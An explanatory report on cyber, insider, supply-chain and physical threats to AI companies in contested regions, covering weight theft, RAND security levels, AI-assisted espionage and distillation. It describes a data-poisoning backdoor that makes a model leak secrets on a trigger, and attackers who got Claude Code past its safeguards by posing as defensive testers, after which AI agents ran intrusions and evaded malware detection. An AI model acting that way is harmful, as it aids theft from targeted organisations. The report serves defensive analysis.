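# Cybersecurity threats to AI companies in politically sensitive regions, and their effect on data security and deployment

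## What does an AI company have to protect, and what makes a region risky?

AI companies face much the same intruders as banks and telephone networks do: criminals after money, employees with a grievance, competitors, and foreign intelligence services. But they hold different assets, including their AI models. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produces by running training data (text, images, recordings, human ratings, practice tasks) through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. After training, the company loads the weights onto servers that answer customers' requests, a stage called inference. Most customers never have access to the weights and instead use the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests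 in and answers out.

These assets are all tied to physical places. Servers need land and electricity, customers live under governments, and employees have homes and families. A company that sells in Abu Dhabi or hires in Taipei puts some of its assets, or some of what its customers have entrusted to it, where some government may have both a reason and a way to attack them.

### What an attacker can take

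In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND gives the weights top priority because they combine the results of every expensive step of training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights pays only for inference, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer can neither monitor the stolen copy nor switch it off. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The size of the weights gives the defender one advantage, because exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's systems)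 of terabytes takes time and leaves traces. None of this applies to open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download.

Unpublished methods are harder to protect because some can be explained in a single conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips can therefore make up part of the gap with better methods.

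A stolen method, though, is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to turn it into a working model. Suppose someone had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a chatbot more helpful, before its inventors published it. The thief would have had no new model to run immediately, but could have used the method to improve every model they trained afterwards. A company cannot undo such a theft, but the damage shrinks as other laboratories discover the same method independently.

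Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND points out, so a thief could often get the same material the same way. The data worth stealing is what the company commissioned, such as expert answers, ratings, custom tasks and exclusive recordings. A rival who copies it saves the expense of producing it and learns what the company is trying to teach its next model, and the company cannot undo that loss. If an intruder alters the data instead, the company can discard the bad material, but it may have to retrain any model already trained on it.

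Customer conversations contain confidential information because users paste contracts, source code, medical questions and draft speeches into chatbots. Criminals can use this material for fraud and blackmail, and an intelligence service can use it to follow what a ministry, a newsroom or a group of exiles is working on. After a breach, the company can fix the security flaw and warn the people affected, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

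Credentials (passwords, access keys, and the tokens that keep a device logged in) have little value in themselves, but they give an intruder access to everything else the company has to protect. They are also the easiest asset to replace, because the company can cancel the old key and issue a new one, though this doesn't undo any copying the intruder has already done. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed credentials, since this depends more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

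The last asset is computing capacity, meaning the chips and data centres themselves. An attacker may want to destroy them or to use them. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a think-tank study based on a visit to the country in late 2024, warns that somebody could divert the computing power of AI chips remotely, even while the hardware stays in place. The owner can usually remove such an intruder and can replace destroyed servers, though replacing them takes money and months.

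### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort these losses into three categories. The first is a loss of confidentiality, which means that someone without permission can read or copy something, as when an intruder steals a model's weights.

Integrity means that nobody has altered a system or its contents without permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which an adversary plants material in the training data so that the finished model reveals its developer's secrets in response to a trigger. Nothing has to be missing, and the model may work normally until the trigger appears.

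Availability means that a system works when people need it. Most outages are temporary, but some cause permanent data loss. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services data-centre zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the company said in September that it could not restore data that existed only in one of them, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

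The three aims sometimes conflict. For example, a second copy of the weights in another country keeps the service running if the first site burns down, but it also gives thieves another place to steal them from.

### What makes a region contested

A contested region is a place where war, territorial dispute or rivalry between states gives a government or its proxies both a motive and a means to reach a company's systems, staff or data. The definition requires both because many governments would like the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), but far fewer can send police to the company's local office. Four kinds of situation fit the definition, and they call for different precautions.

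In a war zone, the danger is physical as well as digital. Ukrainians have lived with both since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Gulf has faced both since 2026, when Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At the end of November, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, by Stephen N R, reported Tehran's warning that it could target American AI infrastructure and set off a crisis worse than the Great Depression. The warning shows intent and is little evidence of ability, but a company choosing a site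 has to weigh it.

Taiwan is under threat because China claims the island and has never renounced using force to take it. A company there has to consider whether it could erase its model weights and move people and data out before a blockade or invasion, and what spies might collect in the meantime.

A rival state is one whose government competes with the company's own, as China's does for an American firm and America's for a Chinese one. The host government may not need to hack the company, because it has courts, police and licensing offices, and it can pressure employees. Rival states suspect each other, and each side has some evidence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that the AI experts consulted for it consistently described foreign states actively targeting American AI. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories,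 but the American intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment also lists AI as a priority target for foreign services. A Chinese developer can point to press reports, cited by RAND, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

The UAE is the clearest example of a state that rival powers court, which CSIS calls a "swing state". Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent years setting up data centres and supplying telecoms networks across the Gulf, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*, the UAE then agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and in July 2026 Washington moved it out of an export category that had included China and Yemen and began to treat it like European countries, South Korea and India.

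The extent of the UAE's break with China is disputed. The Emirati AI company G42 told its CSIS visitors that it had sold its Chinese investments and scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed. The CSIS paper expresses some doubt. It cites a Bloomberg report that the investments had passed to another Abu Dhabi fund under the same national security adviser, and notes that the state telecoms company e& was working with Huawei and Microsoft at the same time. The paper's evidence predates the war and the 2026 rule, so it may understate how far the country has since moved towards Washington. Still, the worry in a courted state differs from that in a rival one, because the host may be entirely friendly while equipment, partners or staff with ties to one power are close to the other power's models.

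A place can belong to more than one of these types. The UAE in 2026 is both courted and under fire, so a company there needs to plan for espionage and missile attacks.

### What each way of operating exposes

A company can do business in a contested region without putting everything it owns there. Five common arrangements, from the most distant to the closest, place different assets within local reach:

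| Way of operating | What is in the region | Assets within local reach |
|---|---|---|
| Selling remote access | Customers and their accounts | Customer conversations, customers' credentials, the model's answers |
| Employing staff | People, laptops, perhaps an office | Staff credentials, unpublished methods, any system those staff can open |
| Using data contractors | Another firm and its workers | Training data, and whatever the instructions reveal about methods |
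| Running inference locally | Servers that hold the weights | Weights, customer conversations, server credentials, computing capacity |
| Installing weights at a customer's site | The model on the customer's own machines | Weights outside the company's control, the customer's conversations |

If a company offers only remote access in a region, its model weights stay elsewhere, but customers can still collect the model's answers and use them to train another model, a process called distillation. Hiring people in the region adds the risk of attacks through employees. RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company. An engineer in a contested region may have the same credentials as a colleague in California but be easier to coerce, because the local police can reach the engineer's relatives.

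Running inference in the region adds more risk than any other single step, because the machines that answer requests must hold the model's weights. CSIS says that hosting weights abroad raises the risk of exfiltration, particularly where data-centre security is poor. RAND's 38 routes to stealing weights also include armed break-in and military takeover, which seem more plausible near a front line than in a Virginia office park.

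Installing the weights at a customer's site exposes them even more, because a separate organisation then runs the model independently. Some customers want this arrangement because it improves their own confidentiality. A defence ministry that runs the model on its own machines, for example, keeps its conversations out of reach of the vendor and the vendor's government.

### How strong an attacker must the company expect?

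RAND built a scale for answering this question from interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing access or infrastructure behind them. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

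| Level | Class of attacker | Rough upper size of one operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
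| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

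The claim of protection is weaker for SL5, the highest level. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The classes describe operations, not countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A company therefore has to guess how badly a government wants what it has, and a war or a chip embargo will raise that guess. The budgets can also mislead, because they cover only a single operation. They leave out the tools a state already owns, such as a stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them), so one more break-in may cost the state little.

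The scale covers insiders, meaning employees, contractors or operators who misuse their access, only from SL3 upward. RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system secured only to SL2. This suggests that a company with staff in a contested region should treat SL3 as a minimum.

SL5 was not achievable when RAND published the scale in 2024. RAND did not believe that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, which is a problem for companies whose business is answering requests over the internet. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

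The scale covers the theft of weights but not sabotage or outages, so a high rating does not show whether a data centre would survive a bombardment. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to unpublished methods with a parallel set of levels. They added theft routes such as reading over somebody's shoulder or drawing a former employee into conversation, which hardly matter for a weights file of several terabytes. They suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

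Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret, and this assumption matters more than any other for contested regions. RAND says companies will have a significantly harder time than its discussion implies if they are based where the intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. The same reasoning should apply to servers that a foreign company places in such a country, so a security rating earned at home may not hold abroad. When a CSIS team toured a G42 data centre in late 2024, G42 and Microsoft representatives said its controls matched typical American commercial standards. The team found no evidence to the contrary, but doubted that commercial-grade security would remain enough to protect data centres against states, whether in the UAE or the United States.

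## How do intruders get into AI companies?

An intruder who wants any of these assets can deceive an employee, use a stolen password or key, get someone hired, come in through a supplier's software, enter the building, or tamper with equipment before it arrives. All six routes exist in California as well as in Abu Dhabi or Taipei. They tend to be easier in a contested region, because a government that already runs the border posts, the telephone network and the police needs less skill and patience than it would to spy abroad.

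### Phishing, and staff who travel

Phishing means tricking someone into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake page. In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that hackers were sending phishing emails to some of its employees at their work and personal addresses. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached what looked like a list of error messages. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a harmless document while a hidden program let the senders control the computer, take screenshots and copy data.

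OpenAI's filters blocked the phishing emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The company does not say what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts, which the filters presumably did not cover. It attributes the campaign to SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that had previously focused on political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) notes that China's government has repeatedly denied similar American allegations and calls them smears.

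A phishing email needs a believable pretext, and contested regions offer many, from visa forms to export paperwork. They also contain people whom a rival state already wants to reach. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes a group of accounts, apparently serving Chinese intelligence, that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and had targets including Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Job offers also work well as pretexts. In August 2026 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that hackers linked to Sandworm, a Russian state group, had been posing as recruiters and IT firms since at least May. According to a summary of the warning by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, the hackers were targeting system administrators, whose accounts give access to far more systems than an ordinary employee's.

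Travel exposes staff to networks their employer doesn't control. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The hackers diverted guests' traffic to their own servers and prepared fake prompts to install malware on guests' phones and laptops. They also stole guest records from hotel management systems, which they could combine with data from the devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers.

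Anthropic's evidence suggests that Midnight Blizzard hacked the Wi-Fi suppliers. American and British officials link the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, lists technology companies among Midnight Blizzard's usual targets, so an AI engineer at a conference in Warsaw could easily interest the group. The hackers had to break into the suppliers because they were working outside Russia. A government that controls the local telecoms company could get much of the same traffic by ordering the company to provide access.

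### Stolen credentials

An intruder with a valid password or key is hard to notice because they look like an employee at work. This kind of break-in can also be fast. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals used a single developer's stolen token to gain full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic suspects the criminals belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

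One of these criminal groups collected credentials in bulk by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and scanning them for keys that programmers had left in the code. The group also stole keys to AI services from victims' software suppliers, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets the thief use a powerful model for free under somebody else's name. It also makes it harder for an AI company to keep particular countries or groups off its service, since the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

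State-backed hackers also seek credentials. In 2023 hackers whom the American government linked to China read American officials' email using a Microsoft signing key they had obtained. Such a key lets its holder forge proof of having logged in. Microsoft hosts other companies' AI models in its data centres, so the security of a developer's models can depend on keys the developer does not control.

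In a contested region, authorities can obtain some credentials through simple coercion. Border guards can take a laptop away for an hour, police can order its owner to unlock it, and a state-run phone company can read login codes sent by text message. The employee may not be free to report any of this to head office.

### Recruited and planted insiders

Linwei Ding's case is the best-documented theft by an employee of a leading AI developer. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, and in December 2023 he downloaded them to his own computer, less than two weeks before he left. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of material covering Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes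 thousands of them work as one machine. The charges did not concern model weights.

While Ding worked at Google, a start-up in China offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. He also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for attracting technical talent. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge during one trip to China so that he would appear to be in the office.

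In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found former Google engineer Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because that crime requires a connection to a foreign state. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

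The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four firms connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator that the department accused of financing Ding's company. MiraclePlus denies investing in it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

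Prosecutors have proved a large theft but have so far failed to prove that Ding was working for Beijing. That distinction matters for diplomacy and sentencing, but less to a company deciding whom to trust. A rival state with plenty of investors, incubators and talent programmes creates a market for stolen know-how, and an engineer can steal for that market without ever meeting a spy. Google eventually detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but Ding had already taken the files.

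North Korea gets its IT workers into companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, often from China or Russia. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them switched on so that the workers seem to be in the country. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that participants in such schemes had obtained work at more than 100 American companies. One worker opened files, including export-controlled technical data, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Most of the workers seem to be there for the wages, which help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes, but they can also use their access for theft or extortion.

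Language models have made the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to write their applications, get through interviews and do the job, and that some appeared unable to program or write professional English without it. The scheme depends on nobody meeting the new colleague in person. A company that avoids opening an office in a contested region for safety reasons may hire remotely instead, and so lose the simplest check on who its employees are.

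A third kind of insider starts out honest and comes under pressure later. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, describe how China's security services pressure people who have relatives or property in China. Intelligence professionals they interviewed said the pressure starts with small penalties, such as limits on a relative's healthcare or career, and can rise to confiscated assets, imprisoned relatives and physical intimidation in the United States. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, cites press reports that Chinese and Russian services also use blackmail and romance against technology workers, and that some of the relationships have led to marriage and children.

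These accounts rest on unnamed officials and press reports, and neither identifies an employee of an AI company who gave in. The tactic is still credible because it takes the state so little effort. Harris and Harris say that China applies it to ethnic Chinese abroad, including some American citizens, but ancestry would be a poor warning sign for employers to use. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, stole eight tools for exploiting zero-days. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) connects the theft with a Russian dealer whose customers include the Russian government. It matters more whether someone can put pressure on an employee or make them an attractive offer, and a posting to a contested region can expose a person of any background to both.

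### Software suppliers

AI developers rely heavily on code that other people write. In late December 2022, an attacker planted a malicious package in test versions of PyTorch, free software that AI researchers widely use to build and train models. For about five days, people who installed the affected versions also installed a program that copied files and login keys from their computers. Because researchers brought the code in themselves, the attacker did not have to choose a laboratory or get past its defences.

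Companies also rent software that runs on the supplier's servers, and a single break-in there can reach all of the supplier's customers. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, intruders breached such a supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A breach of a supplier that produces training data for AI developers can also expose material from several rival laboratories at once.

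Ukraine provided the clearest example of how a contested region adds to this risk. In June 2017 Russian military hackers slipped destructive code into an update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many firms used to file taxes. The code, known as NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian offices through the internal networks of multinational companies and shut down much of the shipping firm Maersk. Maersk was probably not the intended target, but its office in Ukraine ran M.E.Doc. An AI company that opens a branch near a conflict will also need local payroll, tax and telecoms suppliers, and a hostile government has reason to attack all of them.

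### Getting into the building

In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security, published an alarming account of how exposed AI data centres are. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre builders. In November 2024 they visited a data centre that housed AI chips for one of the largest cloud companies, with former special forces and intelligence personnel who looked for ways to attack it. They also spoke to people responsible for securing such sites.

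The report's most widely quoted finding is that an attack costing $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. This combines two people's estimates. A former special forces operator said that someone who already had the necessary components could destroy a key part of the infrastructure for under $20,000. The site's security lead said repairs would take a year, or at least six months. Elsewhere the report puts the cost of the attack at $20,000 to $30,000.

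Nobody has publicly tested the estimate, and outsiders cannot check it because the published version blacks out both the component and the method. The long repair time is more believable than the cost of the attack, since many critical parts have waiting lists of several years. The cost may be out of date, because one of the operators said that inexpensive additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Experienced people looked at one real site and quickly saw a weak point, but one site is not enough to tell how many other data centres share it.

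The Gladstone study is also the origin of a claim that intruders have already stolen intellectual property from an AI data centre. The brothers told TIME that they had heard of the theft, at a leading American technology company, while interviewing national security officials and data-centre operators. They also heard of an attack on a single component that would have put a similar site out of action for months if it had worked. They did not name the companies, the attackers or the stolen material, which could have been the weights of an unreleased model or something much less valuable. The claim is second-hand and unverified, though a company that had suffered such a theft would have good reasons to discuss it only in private.

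An intruder in or near the building may be able to steal secrets without copying any files, by measuring the heat, sound and radio signals that computers give off or the power they draw. This is called a side-channel attack. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which someone reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. They consider it plausible that some states could extract model weights in a similar way under certain conditions, but their evidence for this is redacted. The usual view is that such signals carry far too little information to recover files as large as model weights, and that an attacker would use them to obtain encryption keys instead.

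All of this requires someone to get close to the site, which is difficult and risky for a foreign agent in Virginia. In a contested region, the host government may be able to send inspectors, demand access after a fire-safety complaint, or choose the company that guards the gate. The former special forces operators who toured the American site asked who made the fire alarms and which firm built the site. Those questions matter more when the host government owns the construction company.

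### Tampered hardware

Equipment can arrive at a data centre already compromised. Harris and Harris are most worried about the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main board that monitors conditions such as temperature and power. It keeps working when the server is switched off, and it can read the firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine. Anyone who controlled these chips could operate beneath all the software that normally protects a model. Harris and Harris say that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them. They expect the company is already a target for China, but offer no evidence that anyone has compromised its products.

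They also worry about transformers and other electrical equipment from China. They were told of ways to tamper with parts, but they redact the details. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. No AI company could do that, and perhaps no country could either.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which tampered hardware gave an intruder access to an AI developer. The best evidence that states tamper with hardware comes from the United States. Photographs in documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, show National Security Agency staff opening a parcel of Cisco network equipment on its way to a customer to install a surveillance device. China has similar fears about AI chips.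 In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

Equipment is easier to intercept when it passes through many customs posts, freight companies and resellers, as shipments to contested regions often do. Export restrictions increase the risk, because buyers who cannot get chips openly may turn to middlemen and have little idea who has handled the chips.

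### How AI lowers the attacker's costs

Until recently, most of these operations needed skilled people for each step. In 2024 the group that targeted OpenAI's staff also used ChatGPT, mainly to look up known software flaws and debug code. OpenAI judged that this gave the hackers no capabilities beyond what public resources offered.

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which concludes with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations around the world. Fortune (2025) lists large technology companies among the targets. The attackers got past the model's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm running defensive tests.

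Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding and exploiting flaws, testing stolen passwords and sorting through the data it collected. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results. Anthropic had the best view of the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's servers, so outsiders have had to take most of the details on trust.

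The 2026 campaign against Ukrainian targets, which was behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, used AI more thoroughly. Anthropic found that it had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers used AI to research victims, register web domains, send phishing emails, run commands inside victims' networks, and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also automated the work of evading detection, which used to take spies a lot of time. When a security product detected one of their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote and retested it until the product no longer detected it.

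Some of the victims made products related to AI. The hackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out how the system worked and identifying its parts, its suppliers and an unannounced product. In wartime, one of Russia's main intelligence services can target a Ukrainian company that builds machine vision for drones, even though the company is much smaller than Google or OpenAI.

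These cases make the staff numbers and budgets in RAND's attacker classes look dated. Anthropic says that lone criminals and a state operator each kept up campaigns against several victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Some of RAND's budgets largely reflect the price of human labour, which is falling. A company that prepared only for attackers with a certain number of staff should probably now expect attacks of the same quality from smaller groups, and more often.

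Anthropic sells AI, including to people who defend networks, so it benefits if customers believe that only AI can keep up with AI. It also sees only the attackers who use its own models. On the other hand, the hackers in its 2026 cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on its strongest models. Easier attacks have also made culprits harder to identify. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an operation, but Anthropic says they can no longer rely on that. This is especially difficult for companies in contested regions, which may need to know whether they are dealing with a thief or a neighboring government.

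### Attacks on Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies face attacks too, although outsiders can check fewer of the details. On 27 January 2025, a week after releasing its R1 model, DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. It did not say who was responsible.

The Chinese security firm QAX said the attacks started early in January and grew stronger during the month. It mostly described denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot get through. QAX later reported that two botnets, networks of hijacked devices that criminals rent out, had joined the attacks. Chinese state media also reported the firm's finding that attempts to guess passwords came from internet addresses in the United States.

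An IP address shows where the last machine in the chain was, and that machine's owner may not know that someone else is using it. The public evidence therefore doesn't connect the attack on DeepSeek with the American government or any competitor. A prankster or small-time extortionist can afford to rent a botnet, and DeepSeek had just become one of the most talked-about companies in the world. The company didn't report losing any data. The incident is best understood as an attack on availability by someone unknown, while huge numbers of real new users were already straining the service.

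Chinese officials have made more specific accusations about other targets. In December 2024 China's computer emergency centre said that a suspected American intelligence agency had broken into a Chinese research institute for advanced materials and a large Chinese company working on smart energy and digital information, and had stolen trade secrets. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents, and state media also accused them of taking part in attacks on Huawei.

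Washington rarely confirms or denies such claims, and China has published too little for outsiders to verify them. But the accusation about Huawei has a documented precedent. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters, read employees' email, and obtained source code for some of the company's products. This matters to Chinese AI developers because Huawei now makes China's leading AI chips. Neither government has publicly shown that the other stole a frontier model.

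### Has anyone stolen the weights of a frontier model?

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No company or government appears to have confirmed one in the year since. RAND had counted two leaks by 2024, both through people who had permission to use the weights rather than through break-ins. Somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in 2023, after Meta had given them to approved researchers. Mistral said in 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

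Some people claim that much more has happened in secret. Harris and Harris report that during an investigation from 2022 to early 2024, insiders at leading laboratories told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. In their 2025 report, they say China has "almost certainly" penetrated all of America's frontier laboratories, and that a former defence official told them the same. They do not name the insiders or the models. These people may well know things that the public does not, but an insider can also mistake a widespread suspicion for knowledge, particularly in a workplace where colleagues joke about being spied on.

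A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws to the brothers. He said that one could have given an outsider access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, that the other would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed, and that both had gone unfixed for months. OpenAI told TIME that it was not clear what the claims referred to, and that they seemed outdated. The researcher did not say that anyone had used either flaw to steal weights.

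The absence of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because this kind of theft can easily stay hidden. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service that obtained a frontier model could run it on its own machines and would have every reason to keep quiet. The developer might never find out, and if it did, it might not disclose the theft. *America's Endangered AI* argues that companies often avoid disclosing breaches for fear of criminal investigations and regulatory penalties. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but did not announce the intrusion publicly because the hacker had not taken customer data, and it did not inform the FBI because it believed he was a private individual. The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times more than a year later.

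The lack of publicly known thefts of model weights by states is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one theft in five eventually becomes public. A single theft would then stay secret 80% of the time, and two separate thefts would both stay secret 64% of the time. Ten thefts would all stay secret only about 11% of the time. On these invented numbers, the lack of known cases is much stronger evidence against regular theft by states than against a single theft.

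In September 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of trying to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers on a huge scale, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A company that already had Claude's weights would have had much less need to do this. If the accusation is true, it is a little more evidence that these companies didn't have the weights of the models they were querying, though a spy agency might have a copy it hasn't shared with them.

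## How can a model be copied without breaking in?

A company that sells only remote access still has to provide its model's answers, which leaves the model open to distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The technique is usually legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It becomes illicit when someone breaks the provider's terms or access rules to do it. In 2026 American companies and agencies accused at least eight Chinese companies of illicit distillation.

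### Training on another model's answers

The developer begins with prompts that require the skill it wants to copy, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", records the answers and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains its own model, the "student", on the rest. The student predicts the teacher's answer to each prompt a fragment at a time, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's version more likely. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts of the same kind more like the teacher does.

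Copying a model by training on its answers can take relatively few examples. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples, and published their method. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

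A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a fixed marking scheme. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Other companies allegedly used Claude to write practice tasks or clean up their training data.

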